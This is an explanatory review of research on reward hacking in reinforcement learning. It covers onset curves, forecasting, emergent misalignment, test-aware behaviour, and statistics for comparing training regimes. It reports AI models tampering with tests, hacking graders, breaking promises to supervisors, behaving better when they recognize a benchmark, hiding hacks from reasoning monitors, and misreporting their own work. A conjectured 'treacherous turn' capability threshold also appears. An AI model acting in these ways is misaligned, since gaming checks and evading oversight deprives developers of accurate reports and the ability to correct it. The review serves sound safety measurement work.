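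ln[(1 − h₀) / h₀] / r steps.

If the log-odds of hacking grow by r = 0.05 per step, a run that starts with a hacking rate of 0.1% takes about 138 steps to reach 50%, and one that starts at 1% takes about 92. In the first run, the rate stays below 5% for 79 steps and later climbs from 10% to 90% in 88 steps. Someone watching the rate would see little change for a long time and then a sudden rise, although the log-odds grew at the same pace throughout.

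One experiment suggests a growth rate of this size is realistic. *It's Just a Small Weapon* describes training that deliberately rewarded a model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. On new requests of this kind, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. If the growth was logistic, r was about 0.066 per step.

The logistic curve has a theoretical basis. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and learns by natural policy gradient, a method that scales each update by how much it changes the agent's probabilities. When the learning rate is small, the average path follows the equation above, with r equal to the learning rate times the difference between the machines' average payouts. Individual runs vary around that path because payouts and choices are random.

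*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) points out that this equation is an idealization and that standard gradient ascent on a model's raw scores for each option follows a different one. With two options, the log-odds grow in proportion to h(1 − h) instead of at a constant rate. A rare behaviour appears in few of the sampled outputs, so it contributes little to each update and grows very slowly at first.

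*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same kind of equation to forecast how reinforcement learning will change a language model's behaviours. The forecast uses two measurements taken before training. The first is how common a behaviour is, and the second is how far its reward lies above that of the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group of outputs for the same prompt. After fitting a single learning constant to one run, the report found that combining the two measurements gave more accurate predictions. How common a behaviour is before training therefore helps predict how it will change, but its prevalence could still change dramatically.

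The table compares three assumptions about how the log-odds of hacking grow. Each is scaled so that the share of outputs with hacking rises by 1.25 percentage points per step when that share is 50%.

| Growth of the log-odds per step | Steps to half, starting at 0.1% | Steps to half, starting at 1% | Steps from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (logistic) | 138 | 92 | 88 |
| Proportional to √(h(1 − h)) | 632 | 197 | 107 |
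| Proportional to h(1 − h) | 5,064 | 541 | 133 |

The middle row describes an algorithm such as GRPO on a pass-or-fail test that only hacks can pass. Standardizing the reward gives a rare success a larger advantage, which partly makes up for its rarity.

The visible rise takes a similar number of steps in every row, but the period before it can be dozens of times longer in some rows than in others. A steep rise is therefore weak evidence of how long hacking had been building up. Removing hacks from the data before training also helps much more under some assumptions than under others. Cutting the starting share from 1% to 0.1% delays onset by only 46 steps under logistic growth, but by about 4,500 steps in the last row.

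### Waiting for the first hack

These equations treat the share of outputs that are hacks as changing smoothly, but training can reinforce only the outputs it samples. If 0.1% of outputs are hacks, a batch of 256 contains at least one 23% of the time, so the first hack usually appears within a few steps. At 0.001%, only one batch in about 390 contains a hack. If that probability stayed the same, half of all runs would sample their first hack within about 270 steps, while one run in ten would not have sampled any after 900. Hacking could therefore start at very different times in two runs of the same recipe purely by chance.

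This calculation also makes the simplifying assumption that hacks are equally likely on every prompt. Suppose instead that they all occur on one prompt in 100, where 10% of outputs are hacks. The overall share is still 0.1%, but a batch of 16 random prompts with 16 outputs each has only a 12% chance of containing a hack. A batch that does contain one often contains several, so the reinforcement is stronger. The order of the prompts then helps determine when hacking begins.

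Khalifa and colleagues directly tested how a model's starting tendency to hack affects when hacking begins. They fine-tuned three models of about 3 billion parameters each on sets of 2,000 solutions to their number puzzle, in which 5%, 10% or 20% of the solutions were hacks. They then trained every fine-tuned model with the same reinforcement learning. All three models were slowest to begin hacking when they had been fine-tuned on the 5% set.

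The logistic model fits the final rates less well, since it predicts that hacking will eventually take over whatever its starting share. All three versions of Llama-3.2-3B did reach roughly 80%. But the two Qwen models that had seen 5% levelled off at about 19% and 40%, compared with 45–52% for those that had seen more. This may be because an honest solution earns the same reward as a hack, so hacking loses its advantage on puzzles the model can already solve.

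Similar exposure to hacks also doesn't guarantee an onset of hacking. After fine-tuning on the larger set with about 1.2% hacks, Llama-3.1-8B's hack rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, while the rates for two other models of similar size rose above 80%.

### Forecasting onset

Deng and colleagues tried to predict onset before a run begins. They define onset as the first step where at least half of the sampled outputs involve hacking. This is late to raise an alarm, because on the logistic curve with r = 0.05, hacking passes 5% about 59 steps earlier.

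The 325 runs cover 33 training recipes, all on programming problems with one of two loopholes. In one, the model could write the function that tested its own program. In the other, the prompt showed a few example tests, and a program could earn full reward by passing only those. In these runs, a higher starting rate of hacking did not necessarily lead to an earlier onset. This is consistent with the logistic model, in which onset also depends on the growth rate, r. A run that starts at 1% with r = 0.02 takes 230 steps to reach 50%, but one that starts at 0.1% with r = 0.08 takes only 86.

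The kind of hack also matters. Early in training, many programs passed the example tests because they were partly right, and far fewer because they had the expected answers written into them. Programs with the answers written in later came to dominate, but an overall count of hacks at the start would not have separated the two kinds.

Deng and colleagues built SimHack, a simulator that tracks a model's behaviour without representing its weights. For each training prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other result. At each simulated step, it samples results for the prompts scheduled by the recipe, using their current probabilities, and scores each result relative to the others for the same prompt. It then updates the log-odds for all prompts, including those outside the batch. One part of the update strengthens or weakens changes that training has already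 produced. Another spreads effects between prompts, so reinforcing a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on the rest.

The researchers estimate the size of these effects from a few real runs. To forecast a new recipe, they sample the untrained model to get its starting probabilities, then run the simulation many times. This gives a range of likely onset steps, which is appropriate because the process varies from run to run.

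In the main test, SimHack was fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used to forecast the onset for eight recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. The recipes differed in learning rate, number of rollouts or order of problems. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between predicted and real onsets was 0.85, where 1 means that the simulator put the recipes in the right order. Predicting the median onset of five real runs from five others of the same recipe gave the 24% error mentioned earlier and a correlation of 0.67.

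A simulation based on a smaller model can estimate the median onset better than five real runs of the target recipe, because onset varies so much that five runs give only a rough estimate, whereas the simulator can produce 100 runs with very little compute. The ten small reference runs took about 133 hours of processor time, less than three runs of the larger model.

The average error makes both methods look slightly more accurate than they are, because it includes the recipe with the lowest learning rate, where both had an error of exactly zero. This is probably because no run reached onset and the researchers recorded the last step instead. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs. SimHack also had almost no advantage in predicting early onsets. For the step by which a fifth of runs had reached onset, its average penalty was 7.9%, compared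 with 8.3% for the real runs. A developer who wants to stop training before hacking takes over would care more about predicting that step than the median.

Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems. They designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, picked four for which SimHack predicted good results, and trained real models on them. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders: random, easiest first, most hackable first and most hackable last. The models also solved slightly more problems honestly before onset, a relative gain of 4.7%.

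Changing the order alone can therefore nearly double the time before hacking takes over. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the simulator, because the real runs didn't include any of the hand-made orders that the simulator had ranked lower. People trying to delay hacking might have managed it without the simulator.

Starting with easy problems, a common practice, made hacking start earlier than many of the alternatives did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when fewer correct solutions compete with hacks.

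SimHack can forecast the onset of hacking only for a loophole that researchers already know about and can detect, and only on problems that the reference runs have covered. It also predicts only the first time hacking takes over, and *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes runs in which hacking declined and later returned in a new form.

### Whether hacking brings other misbehaviour

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that other kinds of misbehaviour appeared with the onset of reward hacking, which makes that onset more serious. Models that learned to hack coding tasks from Anthropic's own training also behaved badly on unrelated tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the training never rewarded the wider misbehaviour.

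Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, so outsiders could not check the result directly. Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They used four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, and trained them on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In another, the researchers first fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 invented news articles, blog posts and other documents that described the hacks.

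During reinforcement learning, all four models learned to use the hacks under most settings when the prompt described them. When the models had instead been trained on documents describing the hacks, both Olmo models learned to use them, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Before reinforcement learning, the models trained on documents could often name the hacks but hardly ever used them.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the four document-trained runs that learned to hack, the average misalignment rate across the tests was between 5.7% and 12.8%. Most of this came from one test, Frame Colleague, where the rate ranged from 15% to 65%. On the other tests, the rates were 15% or lower. Two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model, differing only in seed, scored 65% and 39% on Frame Colleague.

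Some of the misalignment may not come from hacking. Comparison models were trained in the same way but with the loopholes closed. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model was significantly more misaligned than its comparison model, but the difference was less clear for the 7-billion-parameter model, partly because its comparison model had itself become slightly misaligned. For two of the four models, fine-tuning on the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning. In a third version, which combined the documents with the prompts, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to hack while its misalignment fell.

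*It's Just a Small Weapon* also found little misbehaviour beyond hacking. After training on hackable programming tasks, the smaller GPT-OSS model hacked 38% of one set of impossible problems, up from 3%. Harmful actions rose only slightly in a separate test of autonomous behaviour, and extreme misalignment stayed near zero. A related model, first trained to follow a written set of rules, lied more often after learning to hack. But its lying also increased after training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks that the researchers had not deliberately made hackable.

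Hacking can thus spread widely without making a model generally malicious, at least in these open models. For most runs, the experiments don't show whether the wider misbehaviour began together with the hacking or built up later, because Golechha and colleagues report misalignment at every checkpoint for only one run. For the others, they chose a checkpoint just after hacking had peaked.

They also noticed that a model's written reasoning may not reveal its hacking. In one pair of runs with similar hacking rates, the model trained with a stronger KL penalty more often reasoned as if it would solve the problem honestly and then hacked anyway. A monitor that reads only the reasoning could therefore record a later onset, or none. The comparison covered very few runs, and the researchers don't claim that the penalty caused the difference.

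### A conjectured capability threshold

A different threshold might separate agents that exploit a fixed scorer from agents that make the scorer itself less reliable. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that divides a limited budget of effort among several qualities of its work, only some of which the scorer can observe. The size of the budget represents the agent's capability. Assuming diminishing returns to effort, the paper proves that the agent never puts more effort into the unobserved qualities than the developer would want, and that the overall result is worse than it could be. This distortion exists at every level of capability, so the proven part of the theory contains no threshold.

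Wang and Huang let the agent spend some effort on producing work that is harder to assess, which reduces the number of qualities the scorer can effectively observe. They also conjecture that there is a critical capability threshold, B*, below which the agent spends no effort on this and above which it spends some. They present this as an economic version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and defects once it is strong.

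The argument compares the agent's return from productive effort with its return from weakening the scorer. When the budget is small, the first units of productive effort are extremely valuable, so the agent has no reason to divert any. As the budget grows, extra productive effort adds less and less, while the benefit of weakening the scorer increases. If both returns change continuously, they must be equal at some budget.

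The unproved step is that the net benefit of weakening the scorer rises steadily with capability. If it doesn't, the two returns could cross more than once, and there would be no single threshold. An agent might start degrading the scorer, stop, and start again as its capability grew. Wang and Huang say a full proof depends on the exact form of functions they leave general. The conjecture also assumes that a scorer's effective coverage never improves as agents become more capable. This is plausible for a fixed scorer, but developers can upgrade theirs.

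Even if the threshold exists, behaviour need not jump there. Suppose that e units of productive effort add 2√e to an agent's score, and each unit spent on weakening the scorer adds 0.5. To maximize its score, the agent spends its first 4 units on productive effort and the rest on weakening the scorer. Weakening the scorer then takes up 20% of a budget of 5 units and 50% of a budget of 8. The behaviour starts once the budget passes 4 units, but it grows continuously from zero. Wang and Huang also conjecture that, just above the threshold, a more capable agent could produce worse results for the developer. They add that this requires a sufficiently sharp transition, which they have not proved either.

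The transitions that Pan and colleagues found are not evidence for this conjecture, because their larger agents found better ways to exploit a reward formula but could not make that formula less accurate.

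## When the measured rate falls: real, temporary and apparent improvement

The measured rate of an undesirable behaviour sometimes falls as training continues. The improvement is real if the behaviour becomes rarer wherever people use the model, and stays rare. It is temporary if the behaviour returns with further training. It is only apparent if the model behaves as badly as before but the detector misses more of the behaviour, or if the model behaves well only in situations that look like tests.

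Real, temporary and apparent improvement can all produce the same falling curve. For example, if cheating rises from 20% to 25% of outputs while the share of cheats that a detector catches drops from 90% to 40%, the reported rate falls from 18% to 10%, ignoring false alarms.

To show that an improvement is real, researchers need to confirm it with a second, independent detector, on new tasks, and in settings where nothing suggests that the model is being tested. They can rule out a temporary dip only by continuing to train, preferably on problems the model can rarely solve without cheating. They can expose an apparent improvement by checking how many known cheats the detector catches at each checkpoint, or by changing the information the model has about its grader (the program or model that scores its outputs).

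### Smaller gaps in stronger models

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far test results overstate the quality of programs written by AI agents. Their 30 tasks range from a reader for a common data format, about 1,500 lines long, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent can see and run tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests then combine the same features without adding any requirements. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, and a hidden test might do both in one query. The measure is

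reward hacking gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap between its visible and hidden scores is practically the share of hidden tests it failed. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps, which means that stronger models generally wrote programs that worked better. Even the strongest model had a gap above zero.

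It is harder to say whether they also cheated less, because honest programs with bugs can fail hidden tests too. If better engineering raised the hidden score from 60% to 90%, the gap would shrink from 40 points to 10 without any change in cheating. Some agents in the study clearly did cheat, including one whose 2,900-line "compiler" had memorized the test inputs, but the trend is stronger evidence that the programs improved than that cheating fell.

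The study also helps separate capability from optimization pressure, because each agent revised its program over many steps using feedback from the visible tests, which adds pressure without changing the model's capability. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout and rose late in the search under two of the three search strategies. The gap at the 90th percentile, where the severe cases lie, often grew as well.

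So extra pressure of this kind didn't produce the improvement seen in stronger models. That improvement may come from their capability or from something in how developers trained them. Stronger models have generally also had more reinforcement learning, so capability and training pressure rise together across models, and the smaller gaps can't be attributed to either alone.

If people give better models longer tasks, the gap they see in practice could stay the same or widen even while it shrinks on any one task. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

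### Lower cheating rates in new releases

Gray Swan's tracker, launched on December 1, 2026, measures cheating more directly. Its reward-hacking test covers ordinary tasks in 11 environments. Faisal reports that the firm repeats each variant of a scenario five times. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, the four open-weight models in 16.6% to 44.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

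The most useful comparison is between successive models from one developer. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The interval for Opus 5.5 ends at 7.8%, well below 14.1%, so the drop is probably not due to chance, though the older model's rate is uncertain too.

However, these are finished products rather than checkpoints from one run, so they can differ in size, data, rewards and amount of reinforcement learning at the same time. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits the model's better alignment to changes that range from the pre-training data to the grading of outputs during reinforcement learning. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Better grading can make cheating earn less reward than not cheating, in which case more optimization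 would reduce cheating. That improvement would be real, but it would be due to the new reward rather than to optimization pressure itself.

Comparing rates from different tests can also give a false impression of progress. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites the evaluator METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on one set of tasks in early 2026. Gray Swan's 4.1% for Opus 5.5 comes from tasks that have little in common with those, so the two figures are not evidence of a twentyfold fall within a year.

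A low rate among agents working alone also does not guarantee a low rate in teams. Vaid placed agents in networks of 256 and found that 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The effect carried over when agents moved to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

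### Hacking that retreats and returns

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also tamper with the tests, though no prompt suggested it.

For roughly the first 10 steps, the models tampered with the tests in many outputs, but most of these attempts failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they switched to honest attempts, few of which succeeded. After about step 25, they went back to tampering with a different method that worked, and it dominated the rest of training. The same sequence appeared with five seeds for each model.

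Reward tilt explains both changes of direction. Suppose honest programs pass 10% of the time and the early kind of tampering succeeds 2% of the time. Honest attempts then average 0.30 points from the tests and tampering averages 0.06, so training makes tampering rarer. If the model later samples a method that succeeds 95% of the time, tampering averages 2.85 points and training favours it heavily. The initial decline happens because failed attempts earn nothing, not because the scorer penalizes tampering itself.

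The shape of the curve here would depend on whether the detector counts attempts or successful hacks. Attempts fall and then rise again, while successful hacks stay low for about 25 steps and then climb, which looks like the sudden onset described earlier. A developer who stopped at step 20 might conclude from either count that the problem had gone away.

Wu and Tang suspected that the return to hacking depended on how scarce honest reward was. To test this, they first switched to easy and medium problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving these honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, did. They then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update, trying caps of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10. Lower caps brought hacking back sooner in both models. The caps are stronger evidence because they change the supply of honest reward directly, whereas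 easier problems may differ in other ways.

Even so, the result for Phi-4-mini may mean only that hacking would have taken longer to return. Suppose one in 50 tampering attempts works. If 20% of outputs tamper, a batch of 256 outputs has a 64% chance of containing a working hack. If honest success has reduced tampering to 0.5% of outputs, the chance is 2.5%. Plentiful honest reward would then protect the model mainly by making a working hack hard to discover, and the model might still discover one in a long enough run.

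Wu and Tang also suggest that the honest period helped the models learn what a passing output looks like and so made the later hacks more effective, but they did not test this. Their evidence comes from two small models with a deliberate flaw in their permissions, so it shows that a rebound can happen, but not how often one happens in large commercial training runs.

### Good behaviour that depends on the grader

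A model might also behave well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model gives the same outputs as one that shares the developer's aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, presents a way to tell these two kinds of model apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

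Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one experiment, the first copy's documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. The researchers used training documents because a capable model might disbelieve preferences stated in the prompt or guess that it was being tested.

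A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure for any feature f, such as the use of list comprehensions:

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the developer prefers the opposite − rate of f when their preferences are reversed.

If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 90% of its outputs and the second in 20%, the grader gap is 70 percentage points. The gap is negative for a model that follows the developer and zero for one that follows neither the developer nor the grader.

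The comparison addresses two other reasons a model might use more list comprehensions, namely that the documents keep mentioning them or that it infers the user would like them too. Both sets of documents discuss both styles, so an equal increase in the two copies would cancel out. The opposing preference also makes it harder for the model to assume that everyone wants what the grader wants.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained the model for capabilities and included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over three features of programming style and 14 coding evaluations, rose from early to late checkpoints, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and the developer,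 the gap changed comparatively little. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing any instruction in the documents.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
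|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |

With more training, the model became more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks. A developer who tested only the first case would see promise-breaking fall by more than half.

The difference between the rows, which grew from 16 points to 78, is more reliable than the individual figures. At the early checkpoint, fine-tuning on either set of documents had reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made both copies more honest. At the late checkpoint, the 87% was close to the model's ordinary rate, so an unmodified copy would have visibly failed this test. The experiment therefore shows how an apparent improvement could arise, but it does not show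 that anyone had mistaken this model for a safe one.

The researchers checked the measure on models whose dispositions they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards. Its average grader gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. A second model that Redwood had trained to hack, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted far less, which matched Redwood's judgement that it had taken up hacking less deeply. Højmark and colleagues also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided with the authority it had learned to please.

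These checks support the measure but don't prove that it isolates one disposition. The inserted beliefs could still affect behaviour in other ways. For example, a later checkpoint may better understand what a grader is, and so connect the documents to its task more readily, without being more reward-seeking. The flat results for other authorities don't rule this out, because reinforcement learning might teach a model about graders in particular. Some models also recognized the choice between user and grader as a test, and sided with the user because they inferred that the test rewarded this. If a reward-seeking model did the same, its measured gap would be too small.

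Reward-seeking and reward hacking can also occur separately. A model may hack out of habit, for example by always skipping hard tests, without considering a grader. A reward-seeking model may never hack if it expects graders to catch it. Training that removes known hacks could therefore reduce the hacking rate but leave reward-seeking as strong as before, or strengthen it by teaching the model what graders check.

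### Models that recognize a test

The o3 checkpoints were research snapshots without safety training, and OpenAI did not release them in that form. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), raises a related concern with a small experiment on released models. It compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on a task designed to tempt models into taking a shortcut. Some prompts began with an extra line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

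| Prompt | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 57% | 34% |
| With the extra line | 53% | 7% |

Cheating fell between versions in both rows, so at least some of the improvement on this task was real. But it fell by 40% without the extra line and by 87% with it, so a benchmark that the model can easily recognize would greatly overstate the improvement. The author calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task and a couple of days' research.

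Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's test, but on a wider set of tempting tasks Fable cheated about 10% of the time and Opus about 30%. Some of Fable's cheats were hard to confirm because its descriptions of its solutions misreported numbers in its own code, which at first made correct flags look like grader errors. Like Constantin's report on the British tests, this suggests that a model's own account of its work is a poor check on whether it cheated.

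OpenAI's safety material for GPT-6 Astra lists the model's awareness of being evaluated among the limits on what its alignment tests can establish. A fall in flagged behaviour on realistic internal tasks is stronger evidence of real improvement than a fall on an obvious trap, because realistic tasks give the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

### Reasoning that stops mentioning the hack

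Golechha and colleagues noticed that a model's written reasoning may not reveal its hacking. On evaluations of reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints from the promise experiment reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

Training can widen this difference. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

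The last pair of percentages gives unmentioned hacks as a share of all hacks, not of all outputs, so it could have risen even if hacking had become rarer. As a rough estimate, if the total number of hacks grew by 26%, in line with the suspicious features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80.

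On this estimate, openly discussed hacks fell by about 10%, while hacking-related terms fell by 61%. The model may have used fewer or milder words for hacks it still acknowledged. A monitor that counted hacking-related terms would have recorded a large improvement even though hacking grew by about a quarter.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the scorer could not see the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but not that it caused the increase in hacking, which an exploitable reward could produce by itself. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google nevertheless treats the case as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning.

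Researchers can look for such a change by testing the detector itself at each checkpoint. They can get confirmed cheats from the altered tests that Zhong and colleagues designed, because no honest program can pass them. If the detector caught 45 of 50 confirmed cheats from one checkpoint and 30 of 50 from a later one, its catch rate would have fallen from 90% to 60%. The standard error of that difference is about 8 percentage points, so the drop would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Each checkpoint needs to be tested with its own cheats, because a detector may still detect an early model's cheats after it has stopped detecting those of a later one.

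A detector can also read a model's internal activations instead of its words. Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming, where the two sentences in each pair differed only in whether they involved an illegitimate shortcut. They averaged the difference in activations between the two sentences across 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, then scored each program by how far the model's activations pointed that way. A randomly chosen hack outscored a randomly chosen honest attempt 97% of the time. Directions for wordiness, formality and code style did little better than chance, at 51–57%.

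In these runs, the average shortcut score rose along with hacking and stayed level when the models could not tamper with the tests. If hacking-related words became rarer while this score stayed high, the improvement would probably be only apparent. The score could also be misleading, especially if developers trained against it and the model learned to hack without activating the direction it measures.

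## Comparing two training regimes: a worked case on sales, election and social media text

When two training regimes produce different rates of an undesirable behaviour, the difference may come from chance, the detector, or the point in training at which researchers compared them. El and Zou (2025) published enough detail in *Moloch's Bargain* to check for each. They trained language models to win over customers, voters and social media users, and measured whether the models' texts became more deceptive or harmful.

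### The experiment

In the sales task, a model reads the Amazon description of an electronics product and writes a one-paragraph pitch. In the election task, it turns the biography of a candidate for the US Congress into a short speech, and in the social media task, it turns a news article into a post. The prompts include an instruction to stay faithful to the source. Each task has 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

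The audience is simulated too. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, plays 20 characters with short biographies, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character reads two texts about the same item, writes down some thoughts and chooses one.

El and Zou used two methods to train two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model to imitate whichever of its two texts most of the audience preferred. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict the 20 characters' thoughts. Each run made a single pass through the training items, so the experiment compares untrained models with trained ones but doesn't show how behaviour changes as pressure increases.

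GPT-4o then acted as the detector, answering a yes-or-no question about each text. For disinformation, the question was whether the text contained numbers that were not explicitly in the source. This catches invented numbers but misses false claims without numbers. For misrepresentation, the question was whether the text recommended, justified or minimized unfair or deceptive business conduct, which is not quite the same as whether the pitch was accurate.

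### Base rates and relative changes

The table shows the share of texts that the detector flagged, averaged over three runs of the detector.

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
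| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populist language (elections) | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts (social media) | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Relative changes can give a different impression of these results than absolute changes. With text feedback, Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by 40%, or about four more flagged pitches per 1,000. Its rate of populist language rose by only 12% with the same method, but this was 32 more flagged speeches per 1,000. Llama's rate of disinformation on social media fell by 29% but was still higher than Qwen's, even after Qwen's had nearly tripled.

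The paper's abstract pairs gains in competitiveness with increases in bad behaviour, but not all the pairs come from the same model and method. The social media figures all come from Qwen with text feedback: a 7.5% gain in engagement, 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

No single trained model had the combination of results that the abstract gives for sales or elections. For sales, the 6.3% gain came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which had a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14.0% rise in the abstract came from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama with text feedback, but the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained 2.4% in votes. Mixing the results doesn't always exaggerate the harm, since Llama with text feedback had a larger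 rise in election disinformation (26.2%) than Qwen.

The gains are percentage points above an even split in direct comparisons with the untrained model, not changes in sales or votes. A reported 6.3% increase in sales means that simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time.

### Difference, ratio and interval

Suppose that regime A shows a behaviour in a share p_A of n_A outputs, and regime B in a share p_B of n_B outputs. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is

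SE = √[p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B].

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting such standard errors with every comparison of models. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives z. If there is no real difference, z falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

The calculation for the ratio of the rates uses logarithms. If x_A and x_B are the numbers of flagged outputs, the standard error of ln(p_B/p_A) is √(1/x_A − 1/n_A + 1/x_B − 1/n_B).

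| Change with text feedback | Difference in points (95% interval) | z | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misrepresentation | +0.4 (−0.5 to +1.3) | 0.8 | 1.4 (0.6 to 3.2) |
| Qwen, social media disinformation | +3.1 (+1.6 to +4.7) | 4.0 | 2.9 (1.7 to 5.0) |
| Llama, social media disinformation | −2.3 (−4.4 to −0.1) | −2.0 | 0.7 (0.5 to 1.0) |

The misrepresentation result is compatible with anything from a 40% fall to a tripling. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain Qwen's rise in disinformation, while Llama's fall is a borderline case.

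These formulas assume that estimates are normally distributed, which is inaccurate for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The same problem may arise here despite the sample of 1,024 pitches, because only about 9 were flagged before training and 13 after.

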